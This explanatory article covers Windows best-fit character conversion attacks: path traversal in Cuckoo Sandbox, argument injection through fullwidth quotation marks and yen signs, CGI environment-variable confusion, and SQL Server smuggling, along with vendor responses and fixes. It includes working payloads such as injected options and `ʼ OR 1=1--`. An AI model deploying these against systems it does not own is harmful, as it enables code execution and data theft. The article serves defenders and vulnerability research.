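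An attacker can use this class only if they can choose the name of a file or folder that a vulnerable program will later read. Escaping or checking the name when the file is created does not help, because the name contains no separator at that point. Checking the name that the ANSI function returns would find the backslash, but programmers have little reason to do this because a name from a folder listing should never contain a separator.

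Tsai and Splitline first reproduced the effect in d8, a developer tool for Google's JavaScript engine, and in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. They considered these ordinary bugs because an attacker would gain little from them, but the bug in Cuckoo Sandbox was more serious.

Cuckoo is an open-source system for studying malicious software. It runs a suspicious program inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that isolates the program from the real one, called the host. It then copies the files the program created to the host, where users can download them through a web page. Cuckoo's developers had not maintained it for years, and its latest official version still required Python 2.7.

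Early versions of Python used either wide or ANSI functions, depending on the type of string that held the path. If the path was a byte string, Python called the ANSI functions and best-fit mapping applied. Python 3.6 removed the problem by adopting UTF-8 for file names on Windows.

In the demonstration, the researchers submitted a program that created a file whose name contained yen signs and several pairs of dots. Inside the virtual machine, this was one harmless file. When the researchers clicked the download button on the web page, Python on the host opened the converted name, which was now a path out of the folder for collected files to Cuckoo's own configuration file. The host sent them that file. They used its contents to work out the PIN of a debugging console, then ran commands on the host through the console.

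The attack therefore defeated the main purpose of the sandbox, which is to keep malicious software away from the host. The attacker had to both submit a sample and use the web page, so a Cuckoo installation that only trusted staff could reach was at less risk than one that accepted samples from the public.

### One string for the whole command line

Argument Splitting depends on a difference between Windows and Unix-like systems such as Linux. When one Linux program starts another, it passes the arguments as a list of separate strings. The new program receives any quotation mark or space in an argument as part of that argument, and nothing has to interpret it.

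Windows passes arguments to a new program as a single string. *The wild west of Windows command line parsing*, an article by the programmer Chris Wellons on null program, traces this design to MS-DOS and, before that, to the operating system CP/M. The design made sense when people typed most commands by hand, because some program had to divide what they typed into arguments. Today most programs are started by other programs, but the calling program still has to join the arguments into one string, and the new program has to split them apart.

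Programs split the command line into arguments in different ways. Windows has a function for this, `CommandLineToArgvW`, but many programs use the C library or their own code instead. Wellons found that the rules vary even between versions of Microsoft's C library, and that five programs could extract five different sets of arguments from the same string. Windows has no function for joining arguments into a command line, so the developers of each programming language have written their own.

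Most programs do follow the same basic conventions:

- A space or tab separates two arguments, unless it is inside quotation marks.
- A quotation mark starts or ends a quoted passage.
- A backslash before a quotation mark makes the mark an ordinary character. Two backslashes before a quotation mark stand for one backslash, and the mark keeps its special meaning.

Programming languages escape arguments according to these conventions. Python puts quotation marks around an argument that contains a space, and a backslash before any quotation mark inside it. PHP's `escapeshellarg` function replaces quotation marks with spaces, then puts new ones around the whole argument. Both methods work against ordinary characters. When Tsai and Splitline tried to add an argument to a command with a normal quotation mark, Python's escaping stopped them.

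### A fullwidth quotation mark from caller to argument list

For example, `show.exe` is a C program that only prints its arguments. It has an ordinary `main` function and runs on a computer that uses code page 1252. A website written in Python starts it with a single argument, which consists of `report-`, the name a visitor typed, and `.txt`.

For the name `May`, the program prints one argument, `report-May.txt`. A hostile visitor types this instead, using fullwidth quotation marks (U+FF02):

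`a＂ ＂--verbose＂ ＂b`

The text then passes through four stages.

| Stage | Text | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Python's list | `report-a＂ ＂--verbose＂ ＂b.txt` | 1 |
| Command line after escaping | `show.exe "report-a＂ ＂--verbose＂ ＂b.txt"` | 1 |
| Command line after conversion | `show.exe "report-a" "--verbose" "b.txt"` | 3 |
| Output of `show.exe` | `report-a`, `--verbose` and `b.txt` | 3 |

Python encloses the argument in ordinary quotation marks because it contains spaces. The argument contains no ordinary quotation marks or backslashes, so Python escapes nothing. Python then passes the command line to Windows through a wide function, and Windows stores it unchanged in UTF-16.

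The command line changes when the start-up code of `show.exe` fetches it with `GetCommandLineA`, which returns four ordinary quotation marks in place of the fullwidth ones. The code then splits the string correctly by the usual rules. The first converted mark closes the quotation that Python had opened, so the space after it separates two arguments.

`show.exe` only prints `--verbose`, but many command-line programs treat an argument that begins with hyphens as an option. The visitor controlled part of one argument and used it to add an option that the website's developer had not intended to allow.

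Python correctly escapes the string it receives. Tsai and Splitline list Python, PHP, Node.js, Rust and Go as languages that cannot stop the attack, because they all finish escaping before the other program converts the text. The caller could refuse fullwidth quotation marks, but the developers of a general-purpose language do not know which programs people will start with it, or whether those programs use ANSI functions.

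The fullwidth quotation mark is dangerous on code page 874 and on code pages 1250 to 1258. The attack also requires that the program receiving the argument reads its command line through an ANSI function and has an option that an attacker would benefit from adding. Many programs meet the first condition because an ordinary `main` function is enough. The researchers found the behaviour in versions of Java, Perl, OpenSSL, curl, wget and the `tar` program built into Windows, among others.

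### A yen sign that cancels a backslash

The Japanese and Korean code pages do not convert the fullwidth quotation mark to an ordinary one. On systems that use them, an attacker can instead use the yen or won sign to interfere with the backslash the caller adds.

Suppose that the same `show.exe` runs on a Japanese computer and that the Python caller passes one argument, `red¥" blue`. This time the quotation mark is an ordinary one. Python notices it and escapes it correctly:

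`show.exe "red¥\" blue"`

If Windows passed this string on unchanged, `show.exe` would treat the backslash and the quotation mark after it as a literal quotation mark. It would print one argument, identical to the one Python was given. But code page 932 turns the yen sign into a backslash, and the start-up code receives:

`show.exe "red\\" blue"`

The two backslashes stand for one literal backslash, so the quotation mark after them closes the quoted text. The space after it now separates two arguments, and `show.exe` prints `red\` and `blue`.

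This input splits the argument only because Python adds a backslash before the quotation mark. Without that backslash, the yen sign would have become the only backslash before the quotation mark and would have escaped it.

Tsai and Splitline say Argument Splitting is possible on Japanese and Korean systems, with limitations. One likely limitation is that the caller has to let an ordinary quotation mark through in escaped form. PHP's `escapeshellarg` replaces these marks with spaces, so this exact input would not work there. They list no Argument Splitting attack for the Chinese code pages, but note that any character that converts to a space or tab could also separate arguments.

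### From an extra argument to control of a computer

The harm an extra argument can do depends on the options of the program that receives it. It differs widely between two of the researchers' cases.

The first is ElFinder, a web-based file manager written in PHP. By default, it can create and extract archives, which are single files that hold many others. On Windows it uses the built-in `tar` program for this. ElFinder's developers had recognised the risk of using visitors' file names in a command and escaped every argument with `escapeshellarg`.

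The Windows `tar` program, however, converts its command line to a code page. A visitor who puts fullwidth quotation marks in the name of a new archive can therefore add an option to the command. One of `tar`'s options names a program for compressing the archive, and `tar` runs whatever program is named. The researchers demonstrated this on a server with code page 1252 by opening the Windows calculator, a conventional way to prove that an attacker can run any program.

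The attacker needs permission to create an archive in ElFinder and choose its name. The mistake lies in the combination of two components, because `escapeshellarg` produced a correctly escaped command and `tar` correctly split the command it received.

The researchers achieved similar results in two programming tools. In TortoiseGit, a user had to copy a project from a malicious address. In RStudio, a user had to open a project in a folder with a malicious name and then click once.

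The second case is Microsoft Excel. When someone double-clicks a file, Windows starts the program assigned to that file type and passes it the file's name as an argument. Anyone who names a file therefore controls part of a command line, without needing a vulnerable website or any other program that handles a visitor's text.

Tsai and Splitline gave an Excel file a name with fullwidth quotation marks, dots and slashes. When a user opened the file, Excel's conversion split the name into several arguments, including the address of a second file on a server the researchers controlled. Excel had no option to run a program directly, but when it contacted the server, Windows tried to log in with the user's identity. The researchers forwarded this login attempt to another system on the victim's network, a technique called an NTLM relay, and used the resulting access to run code.

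The demonstration worked even though Windows marks files from the internet as untrusted and Office opens such files in a restricted mode, Protected View. Microsoft accepted the Excel flaw as a vulnerability, numbered CVE-2024-49026. The attack is harder than the one on ElFinder because a victim must open a file with a strange name on a network where the relayed login will be accepted.

### Environment variables between a web server and a CGI program

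The third class, Environment Variable Confusion, arises when one program writes an environment variable and another reads it through `GetEnvironmentVariableA` or `getenv`. The two programs then have different versions of the same text. CGI is an obvious example because the web server copies parts of each request, including the path, query string and headers, into variables for the CGI program.

The researchers' first example is a hypothetical website with a CGI program written in Perl. The program reads the rest of the web address from the variable `PATH_INFO` to decide which page to return. The web server refuses any address containing `/admin` because the administrator wants to keep outsiders away from that page.

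An attacker requests `/àdmin` instead. The address does not match the rule, so the server accepts the request and stores `/àdmin` in `PATH_INFO`. On a computer with code page 1250 (Central European), which lacks à, Perl reads the variable as `/admin` and returns the protected page. Code page 1252 (Western European) contains à, so on a computer that uses it, Perl would receive `/àdmin` unchanged and the page would probably not be found.

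The second example also involves PHP-CGI, but not command-line options. A web address can continue after a script's name, as in `/index.php/foo/bar`. Apache and other servers pass the whole path to PHP-CGI, which must find where the script's name ends and the additional path begins. An attacker might try to disrupt this by adding steps to a parent folder, but the server checks for these and rejects them.

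The server does not recognise a yen sign as a folder separator, so it accepts a path with yen signs in place of backslashes. On a Japanese system, Windows converts the yen signs to backslashes when PHP-CGI reads the environment variable, and the path can then point to a file outside the website's folder.

What the attacker could learn or do depended on the web server. With Apache, PHP-CGI returned the normal page if the file named in the path did not exist and an error if it did, so an attacker could find out which files were on the computer but not what they contained. With Microsoft's web server, IIS, and a PHP setting called `doc_root`, the attacker could read the files, and PHP might also run any code the attacker had managed to place in one of them. Tsai and Splitline considered this combination rare in practice and classed it as a bug rather than a vulnerability.

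In this class of attack, the attacker must control text that one program passes to another in an environment variable. Web servers normally pass such text to CGI programs, but this is unusual for most other software.

The researchers do not limit the class to particular code pages, because which character is dangerous depends on what the check looks for. A rule that blocks the word "admin" fails if the code page in use converts another character to any of the word's five letters, whereas a rule that blocks backslashes fails only if the code page converts another character to a backslash.

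The web server also limits which characters an attacker can use. Tsai and Splitline list only characters from U+0000 to U+00FF for Apache. This range includes the yen sign (U+00A5), the soft hyphen (U+00AD) and à (U+00E0), but not the fullwidth characters. This probably explains why they list the fullwidth backslash as a way into other folders on IIS but not on Apache.

The web server's language cannot prevent the problem by escaping the text, because an environment variable has no special characters to escape. The server stores the approved text unchanged, and Windows converts it only when the CGI program reads it. In both examples, the CGI program would have to repeat the server's check on the value it reads, or read the variable through a wide function and compare the original text.

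## Who should fix affected Windows programs, and what has been fixed

Between May and August 2024, the DEVCORE researchers reported 14 programs that best-fit mapping exposed to attack. By January 2025, five of the reports had led to a fix or to a CVE number, the public identifier of a vulnerability. Tsai and Splitline list these outcomes:

| Outcome by January 2025 | Programs |
|---|---|
| CVE number | PHP-CGI, Apache Subversion, Microsoft Excel, Perforce |
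| Fix, with no CVE number listed | PuTTY's plink |
| Developers declined to fix it | curl, Microsoft's tar, Microsoft's rasphone, Perl, PostgreSQL's psql |
| Fix pending | Oracle's Java |
| Program no longer supported | wkhtmltopdf |
| No reply | GNU Wget |
| Other | OpenSSL |

Most of the disagreement was about Argument Splitting, in which a converted character splits one command-line argument into several. Microsoft blamed the programs that pass untrusted text to other programs, while developers of the receiving programs blamed Microsoft.

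### Whose mistake it is

Microsoft's security team received three of the reports and at first rejected them all as not severe enough. It argued that the attack needs a separate application that puts untrusted input on a command line, and that doing so "in itself is a vulnerability". Tsai and Splitline replied that programs often need to use such input, and that complex web applications can hardly avoid it.

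As Microsoft says, the attack needs another program to call the affected one, but the callers in the researchers' demonstrations had escaped their input. Python, for example, escapes arguments by the rules of Microsoft's own C library. The receiving program's start-up code converts the command line afterwards, so the escaping can fail even when the caller follows those rules exactly.

The argument is weakest for Excel, which receives the malicious file name from Windows rather than from an unrelated application. This may be why Microsoft accepted the Excel report on the third attempt, while the other two remained unresolved.

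*Unicode-to-ASCII conversion on Windows can lead to argument injection and more* (Splitline, 2024) reported the problem to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Extra arguments could make curl download a file from an attacker's server and save it in a folder the attacker chose. The project closed the report within a week as not applicable. Its author called curl "a victim here, not the responsible party", but said the project should consider a mitigation if one was possible.

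The description is fair about the cause, because curl's code does not request best-fit mapping. But the people who compile curl can avoid the conversion. Tsai and Splitline found that Microsoft's own build of curl, which is included in Windows, was unaffected because it uses a different entry point.

Perl's maintainers concluded that the problem looked more like a Microsoft bug than a Perl bug. They do not publish compiled Windows versions of Perl, but leave that to distributors such as Strawberry Perl and ActiveState, whose versions were both affected. This adds the distributors to the dispute, and they and the maintainers can each expect the other to act.

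The cause is in Microsoft's start-up code, and only Microsoft could remove it for all programs at once. A receiving program's developers can still protect that program. The calling program's developers are the most responsible under Microsoft's argument, although they have the least control.

### Replacing `main` with `wmain`

A C program for Windows can begin at `wmain` instead of `main`. The start-up code then splits the original UTF-16 command line and passes on the arguments without converting them to a code page. Because `wmain` receives a different type of string, developers have to change the variables and functions that handle arguments throughout the program. Tsai and Splitline describe this work as painful and error-prone.

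The developers of SQLite, a small database engine, found a cheaper method in December 2025. Their code, which Chromium (2025) also carries, is a short wrapper that works in three steps:

1. The start-up code calls the wrapper's `wmain` with arguments that it has already split.
2. The wrapper converts each argument from UTF-16 to UTF-8, which needs no substitutes.
3. The wrapper passes the results to the program's original `main` function, under a new name.

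A developer only has to add three lines before `main` and include the wrapper when compiling, but the rest of the program must then treat the arguments as UTF-8. In *CLI on Windows*, a thread on SQLite's forum, a user traced a file-name error to code that didn't do this. SQLite's command-line shell had read its arguments through `wmain` and converted them to UTF-8, but then passed a path to a C library function that interpreted it using the computer's code page. On code page 1252, such a function would look for `cafÃ©.db` instead of `café.db`.

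Curl has had similar trouble. Its source code has been able to use `wmain` since 2020, but only when compiled with a Unicode option. According to a comment in curl's *broken UTF-8 encoded content terminal output on Windows*, the official Windows builds had the option on from version 7.71.0 to 7.77.0. Curl's Windows builders later discussed why the builds leave it out, and described the Unicode support as complex, still incomplete and incompatible with other builds. For example, a Unicode build expects file paths in UTF-8 but gets the path of the user's home folder in the code page.

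The official curl builds for Windows still appear to be exposed in late 2026. The latest is version 8.23.0, dated 14 October (curl, 2026). In April, the curl build project's list of features did not include Unicode for Windows, and curl's *Known Bugs* still lists arguments that non-Unicode builds cannot handle. Someone who replaces the curl supplied with Windows with the official build may therefore lose a protection without knowing it.

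In January 2025, Oracle had a Java fix pending, and Perl's maintainers had no plans for a fix. Either situation may have changed since then.

### Why PostgreSQL's developers preferred an error

For PostgreSQL, a database system, `wmain` could introduce new errors. Noah Misch, a PostgreSQL developer, raised the problem after the project's security team received a report about the fullwidth quotation mark. Misch (2024), in the opening message of the thread *Reject Windows command lines not convertible to system locale*, proposed that PostgreSQL's programs refuse some command lines.

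The difficulty is that existing callers use the ANSI functions to send bytes that are not really in the computer's code page. Misch gives the example of a caller that wants to name a yen sign in UTF-8, which is the two bytes C2 A5. On a computer with code page 1252, the text passes through these stages:

| Stage | With `main` | With `wmain` |
|---|---|---|
| Caller sends | bytes C2 A5 | bytes C2 A5 |
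| Windows stores | Â¥ | Â¥ |
| Program receives | bytes C2 A5 | Â¥ |
| PostgreSQL reads | ¥ | Â¥ |

The two conversions in the `main` column cancel out, so the program works even though Windows misreads the bytes in between. With `wmain`, there is no second conversion, so PostgreSQL looks for an object with a two-character name. Misch thought the change would "create as many vulnerabilities as it solves" until every caller had been updated.

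Misch's patch instead makes a program exit with an error if Windows cannot convert its command line to the code page without loss. This stops the attack without changing the bytes in the table. According to Misch's reply, the reviewer, Thomas Munro, thought this made sense because Windows did not seem to have a way to report that the conversion had lost information.

Misch first planned to reject every character above U+00FF, but found that this would also reject harmless text. On code page 1252, the euro sign is byte 0x80. Windows stores it as U+20AC, which is above the limit, but converts it back to byte 0x80 without loss. The fullwidth quotation mark is also above the limit, but Windows converts it to an ordinary quotation mark. A program therefore has to test whether each character is unchanged after conversion to the code page and back, rather than checking the size of its code point.

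The patch does not cover environment variables, which Windows converts in the same way. Misch suggested checking the variables that PostgreSQL uses, but left the question open. It is unclear whether the project adopted the patch.

### UTF-8 for one program

Developers can keep `main` and the ANSI functions if they change the code page to UTF-8. Since Windows version 1903, released in 2019, a program can request this in its manifest, a block of settings stored inside the program file. The Intel engineer Macieira (2026) explained on a C++ mailing list that the ANSI functions then return UTF-8 to that program, while the wide functions work as before. The change also applies to file names and environment variables.

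The UTF-8 manifest setting requires a recent version of Windows. Curl's official builds support versions back to Vista, so the setting would not protect curl users on the oldest systems. Windows also allows strings that contain half of a two-unit UTF-16 character. These strings have no valid UTF-8 form, and according to the blog null program, a program with this setting cannot handle them on its command line.

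Switching an older program's code page to UTF-8 without reviewing its code could also introduce a new vulnerability, a buffer overflow. In an online discussion of the study by Tsai and Splitline, a commenter noted that some programs write the converted text into the memory that held the UTF-16 text. This is safe with almost all older code pages, which never need more bytes than UTF-16. But the infinity sign takes two bytes in UTF-16 and three in UTF-8, so a long string of them would run past the end of the memory.

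A manifest can also select a fixed older code page. Misch suggested this for PostgreSQL once its developers can assume Windows 11, so that its programs would no longer depend on each computer's settings. But if the developers chose code page 1252, Windows would still convert the fullwidth quotation mark to an ordinary one, so they would also need the proposed error check.

### UTF-8 for the whole computer

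Windows has a setting that makes UTF-8 the code page for all programs. Tsai and Splitline say turning it on is the only thing an ordinary user can do, and they expect similar vulnerabilities to continue until Microsoft enables the setting by default. Microsoft has labelled it a beta feature since about 2019, and its side effects are uncertain.

PostgreSQL's developers found one side effect of the UTF-8 setting. In *Windows UTF8 system locale*, Misch describes sending every byte from 80 to FF on a command line under Windows Server 2025 with the setting on. Windows replaced each byte with U+FFFD, the character Unicode reserves for unreadable text, because none formed valid UTF-8.

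This matters for `pg_dumpall`, which backs up all the databases on a server. For each database, it starts a second program and passes that database's name on the command line. PostgreSQL allows names in encodings other than UTF-8, so Windows may change a name when it is passed, and the second program then reports that the database does not exist. On a computer set to UTF-8 or another multibyte code page, anyone allowed to create databases could choose a name that prevents a successful backup and restore.

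Another developer, Michail Nikolaev, switched the setting on under Windows 11 and ran PostgreSQL's tests. One test of database names failed and the others appeared to pass. Misch then found that the same test failed on the Japanese code page 932. The test had existed for more than eight years, so few people, if any, can have run it on a Japanese system. Munro regretted that Windows does not report an error, and could not imagine any benefit from "lossy, non-error-raising implicit conversions" in handling a program's arguments.

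The replacement character is less dangerous than a best-fit substitute because it does not end a quotation or begin an option. But even with the setting, conversion can still lose information when a program sends bytes in another encoding. One of several repairs Misch suggested for `pg_dumpall` was to write the database name to a temporary file and put only an ASCII label on the command line, so that Windows would have nothing to change.

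The commenter who warned about memory also proposed a smaller change for Microsoft. The ANSI functions could keep their code pages but write a harmless character, such as x, wherever they now use a best-fit substitute. This would probably break fewer programs than switching to UTF-8, but text that people can now read approximately would be harder to read.

### OpenSSL's switch and Cygwin's start-up code

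OpenSSL, a set of encryption tools, already had a partial solution when the researchers reported the problem. If the environment variable `OPENSSL_WIN32_UTF8` has any value, the program discards the converted arguments, reads the original command line through a wide function and splits it again. This protection against Argument Splitting was accidental. OpenSSL added the variable to help people exchange data with other systems and open certain password-protected files, according to *Windows*, the note that introduced it.

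A caller can set the variable without waiting for a new version of OpenSSL, but few callers know they need to. Tsai and Splitline showed that when the variable is not set, a passphrase written by an attacker could add an option that loads program code from the attacker's server. The source code of version 3.6.1, released in 2026, still leaves the protection off by default, as OpenSSL's *win32 init* shows.

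Cygwin, which lets software written for Unix-like systems run on Windows, avoids the problem without requiring anything from the caller. In January 2025, users wondered whether it was affected, because its source code contains a version of `GetCommandLineA` that calls the best-fit routine `RtlUnicodeStringToAnsiString`. Vinschen (2025), in *Cygwin main function*, replied that this function is only a wrapper for external applications. Cygwin prepares the arguments for `main` in separate start-up code that does not rely on the wrapper.

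The example supports the view that the start-up code is the important component. A Cygwin program can keep an ordinary `main` function because the start-up code's maintainers have handled the conversion once for every program that uses it.

### The warning Microsoft added

The DEVCORE researchers also asked CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates responses to vulnerabilities, to help them reach a wider solution. After several months, Microsoft added security remarks to the reference page for one function, Microsoft's *GetCommandLineA function (processenv.h)*. They state that the conversion is lossy for most code pages and describe two dangers, both on code page 1252:

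- A file name can change. Ā (U+0100) becomes A, so the program may open the wrong file.
- The division into arguments can change. The fullwidth quotation mark becomes an ordinary one, and the Unicode hyphen (U+2010) becomes the ASCII hyphen that begins an option.

The second hyphen, U+2010, adds to the researchers' examples. A caller on a Western European system might refuse any file name that begins with an ordinary hyphen, but a name that begins with U+2010 would pass that check and still be read as an option after conversion, so an attacker would not need a quotation mark.

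Microsoft recommends using `GetCommandLineW` or a UTF-8 manifest. Both are changes to the receiving program, which is hard to reconcile with the Microsoft security team's position that the caller is at fault.

In its remarks on `GetCommandLineA`, Microsoft does not mention that `main` also receives converted text. Earlier on the same page, it offers `main` and `wmain` as alternatives for obtaining arguments without saying that only `wmain` avoids the problem. Programmers who never call `GetCommandLineA` themselves also have little reason to read the page. When Tsai and Splitline published their study, Microsoft had not added a similar warning to the documentation for the other ANSI functions they examined, such as those that read environment variables and list folders.

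### One flaw in SQLite, two severity scores

SQLite's wrapper fixed a vulnerability in `sqldiff`, which compares two databases. The program's `-L` option loads a library of code before the comparison, in case the databases need custom sorting rules. An attacker who controlled part of a command-line argument could use best-fit mapping to add this option and load hostile code.

A researcher credited as Vincent55 found the flaw in SQLite, and its developers fixed it on 26 December 2025. In a comment in the new code, they called WorstFit an "(unfixed) Windows bug" and their change a work-around. The vulnerability, CVE-2025-71316, became public on 4 June 2026, more than five months after the fix. Debian's *CVE-2025-71316* marks its Linux packages as unaffected because the flaw is specific to Windows.

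CISA rated the flaw under two versions of CVSS, a standard severity scale from 0 to 10. It raised both scores within two hours of publishing the record. The history kept by OpenCVE (2026) shows which assumptions changed:

| | First rating | Revised rating |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attack comes from | the same computer | a network |
| Access the attacker needs beforehand | a low-privilege account | none |
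| CVSS 3.1 score | 7.8 (high) | 9.8 (critical) |
| CVSS 4.0 score | 7.3 (high) | 9.2 (critical) |

CISA changed its assumption about who could supply the argument, while the description of the flaw and the assumed damage stayed the same. `sqldiff` only compares files, so a remote attacker needs another program to start it with text from the network. The first rating is closer to the real risk for a developer who uses `sqldiff` only on their own files, and the revised rating is closer for a website that runs it on files that visitors have named.

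Other published assessments do not settle the matter. CISA's advisory, *VA-26-155-01* (2026), still gives the original score of 7.8. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry, *CVE-2025-71316 Detail*, shows CISA's 9.2 but no independent score. The GCVE record (2026) contains two CISA entries made less than nine hours apart, one reporting that a demonstration of the attack exists and the other reporting none. It also includes a statistical forecast from September 2026 that put the chance of exploitation at about 0.4%, lower than for roughly 70% of the vulnerabilities rated.

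A critical score and a low forecast are compatible, because CVSS measures how serious an attack would be under stated assumptions, not how likely it is. For `sqldiff`, the most important assumption is that a vulnerable caller exists. Microsoft's security team gave the need for such a caller as a reason to reject reports, whereas CISA assumed one exists in its revised score. Knowing which programs start `sqldiff`, and whether outsiders can influence the arguments, would help an administrator decide how urgently to update it more than either score would.

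## Silent conversion in databases and network libraries

Even if a program avoids every ANSI function, best-fit mapping can still replace characters in text it sends to a database. The database server does the conversion, so using a different entry point or a UTF-8 manifest in the program doesn't prevent it. In *SQL Smuggling*, Douglen (2007) described an attack of this kind on Microsoft's SQL Server, 17 years before Tsai and Splitline published their study.

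### A quotation mark that appears inside the database

Programs send instructions to a database as queries in SQL, a language in which single quotation marks enclose text values. If a website copies a visitor's text into a query, a quotation mark in that text can end the value early, and the database then reads the rest of the text as part of the instruction. Exploiting this is called SQL injection. Many websites try to prevent it by refusing single quotes or by doubling them. Doubling works because SQL treats two single quotes in a row within a text value as one literal quote.

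SQL Server's narrow text types, such as `varchar`, normally use a code page, while its wide types, such as `nvarchar`, use Unicode. When a wide value enters a narrow column or parameter, the server applies best-fit mapping. For example, it replaces the modifier letter apostrophe (U+02BC) with an ordinary single quote (U+0027).

Douglen's example is a stored procedure, a small program inside the database that other programs can call. The procedure takes a name as a `varchar` parameter, puts it between quotes in a new query and runs that query. A hostile visitor could type a modifier apostrophe followed by `OR 1=1--`:

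| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Web page receives | `ʼ OR 1=1--` |
| Web page searches for U+0027 | no match, so it passes the text on |
| Procedure receives | `' OR 1=1--` |
| Procedure runs | `select * from dataTable where name = '' OR 1=1--'` |

The two hyphens start a comment, so the database ignores the last quote. The condition `1=1` is always true, so the procedure returns every row of the table instead of the rows for one name.

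A web application firewall (WAF), which inspects requests before they reach a website, would miss the quote for the same reason the web page does. Searching for encoded forms of the quote does not help either, because U+02BC is a different character, not an encoded form of U+0027.

The new quote is dangerous only because the procedure builds a query out of the value. If the procedure compared the parameter with the column directly, the database would already have analysed the query and would treat the quote as part of the name being searched for. The conversion could still produce a wrong result, such as a search for Adam when the visitor typed Ādam, but the visitor could not add instructions. Douglen acknowledged this limit and wrote that an application built according to good practice would probably be safe. Douglen added that many real systems built queries out of values, often because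 of old code or third-party products, but named none.

A check can refuse U+02BC, as Douglen concedes in the paper, so the conclusion that "you cannot block data that is not there" is too strong if taken literally. The practical difficulty, as on Windows, is listing every character that converts to one the check is meant to block, for each database and version. Douglen also suspected that an older connection library for MySQL, another database system, made similar conversions.

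The paper recommends accepting only characters on a short list, such as unaccented letters and digits. This works because the conversion leaves those characters unchanged, so the database receives exactly what the check approved. A looser rule that accepts any letter would fail, because Unicode classifies U+02BC, the modifier letter apostrophe, as a letter. The drawback of the strict rule is that it rejects names such as O'Leary and Łukasz.

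Readers of a security mailing list were unimpressed by the claim that this was a new class of attack. Oleary-Steele (2008), in *RE: SQL Smuggling*, suggested "Bypassing Broken Input Validation Filters" as a better title, but also posted a script that rewrites a query in fullwidth and other lookalike characters for use against Microsoft's web server, so the critics did not dispute that the conversion happens. Another participant, Tim, argued that the proper fix is a parameterized statement, in which the program sends the query and the values separately so that the database never reads a value as an instruction.

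Tim's advice is right, but a developer has to apply it to every query. In Douglen's example, the web page can already pass the name to the procedure as a separate parameter. The injection happens in the second query, which the procedure assembles from text, so a developer who checks only the web page would find nothing wrong.

### What SQL Server did with a fullwidth less-than sign

In tests at Synacktiv, published in July 2026, Zanni found that SQL Server can apply the conversion even when the destination column is wide. He tested SQL Server 2016 and 2019 on a French version of Windows, where narrow columns use code page 1252 by default. SQL Server mislabels this code page in its own description as Latin-1, a similar but smaller character set.

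Zanni created a table with one narrow and one wide column and inserted the fullwidth less-than sign, U+FF1C, into both. SQL Server reported no error, and both columns returned an ordinary less-than sign. This was expected for the narrow column, but the wide column can store U+FF1C, so the server must have replaced the character before storing it.

To find the cause, Zanni tried other collations, which are SQL Server's rules for sorting and comparing text and also determine a column's encoding. They made no difference. Three of the programs used to send the queries gave the same result, but a fourth, DBeaver, stored the character correctly, so the fault seemed to lie with the other three. Zanni learned by chance from a video that the cause was how the query was written. SQL Server treats text between plain quotes as narrow, whatever column it is going into, unless the letter N comes before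 the opening quote.

| Text in the query | Stored in the narrow column | Stored in the wide column |
|---|---|---|
| `'＜'` | `<` | `<` |
| `N'＜'` | `<` | `＜` |

In the top row, SQL Server converts the character while reading the query, so the wide column stores an ordinary less-than sign. The original character is preserved only when the column is wide and the query uses the N prefix. Values sent as separate parameters need no prefix, but the developer must still give the parameter a wide type, which the parameter in the *SQL Smuggling* procedure lacked.

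The bottom row matters for websites that escape text before storing it. PHP's `htmlspecialchars` function replaces the less-than sign with a code that browsers display but don't treat as the start of a tag. Zanni gave the function a script written with other angle brackets, which it left unchanged because browsers don't read them as tags. When the text was stored in a narrow column and read back, it had become a working script element, even though the query had used the N prefix. A website that escapes text after reading it from the database would be protected, because the conversion would already have happened.

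Zanni also described a website that saves an uploaded file under its original name and records that name in a narrow column. If the name contains set minus signs (U+2216), they are backslashes when the name is read back from the column. The file on the disk is harmless, but a program that later opens the recorded path may leave the upload folder and read a system file. As with PHP-CGI, only one of the two copies of the string has been converted.

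SQL Server has no strict mode that rejects characters a column cannot store. Since SQL Server 2019, developers can give a `varchar` column a UTF-8 collation, which lets it store Unicode characters without substitution. String literals still need the N prefix, however. In Zanni's test, a literal without the prefix lost its fullwidth sign before it reached a wide column with a UTF-8 collation.

Zanni recommends using a different database system, which is drastic advice for anyone with an existing application. Wide types with prefixed literals would have prevented the changes seen in these tests, but they are hard to apply everywhere because SQL Server can also convert a wide value to a narrow one in the middle of an expression. The tests covered the first service pack of SQL Server 2016 and the original release of SQL Server 2019, so later updates may behave differently.

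With the default French collation, which ignores case, SQL Server also treated ß and SS as equal, but it stored both strings as entered. A website that compares new user names with a forbidden name character by character could therefore accept one that the database later matches to the forbidden name.

### When the question mark is the dangerous character

A character with no best-fit substitute normally becomes a question mark in a narrow column, which can also have a special meaning. Zanni stored the text `<ʭphp`, which contains a rare phonetic symbol, and got back `<?php`, the marker that opens a section of PHP code. A filter that blocks question marks would have accepted the original. The text would do harm only if it also ended up in a file that the web server runs as PHP.

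The other uses Zanni lists are more ordinary:

- In a command shell, a question mark in a file name stands for any one character, so `report?.txt` can refer to `report1.txt` and `report2.txt`.
- In a regular expression, a pattern for searching text, it makes the previous character optional. The pattern `admins?` matches both `admins` and `admin`.
- In a web address, it begins the query string, so a server may read the rest of a file name as parameters.

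An attacker who wants a question mark has an enormous choice of characters. UTF-16 has 65,536 possible 16-bit units. Unicode reserves 2,048 of them for the two halves of rarer characters, and the table for code page 1252 has records for 698. Under Microsoft's published procedure, the number that become a single question mark is

65,536 − 2,048 − 698 = 62,790.

This includes code points to which Unicode has not yet assigned a character. By comparison, at most 22 characters become a less-than sign.

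A check that lists forbidden characters therefore cannot guard against the default character, but the simpler rule of rejecting any character the code page lacks would work.

### Keeping only the lowest eight bits

SQL Server's `ASCII` function returns the number of the first character in a string. For the fullwidth less-than sign (U+FF1C), Zanni got 60, the number of the ordinary less-than sign, because the function applies best-fit mapping to its input. If it had kept only the last byte of U+FF1C, the result would have been 28 (1C in hexadecimal), which is a control code.

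Some software does keep only the last byte. This is byte truncation, and it follows a rule that needs no table:

f(c) = c mod 256.

Here c is the character's number, and the result is the remainder after dividing it by 256. The Polish letter Ł is U+0141, or 321 in decimal, so the remainder is 65, or 41 in hexadecimal, which is the letter A.

The preimages are easy to count. As Zanni (2025), in *Unicode as low-level attack primitive*, explains, code points run from 0 to 1,114,111. If a program reduces the whole code point to one byte, each of the 256 results has

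1,114,112 ÷ 256 = 4,352

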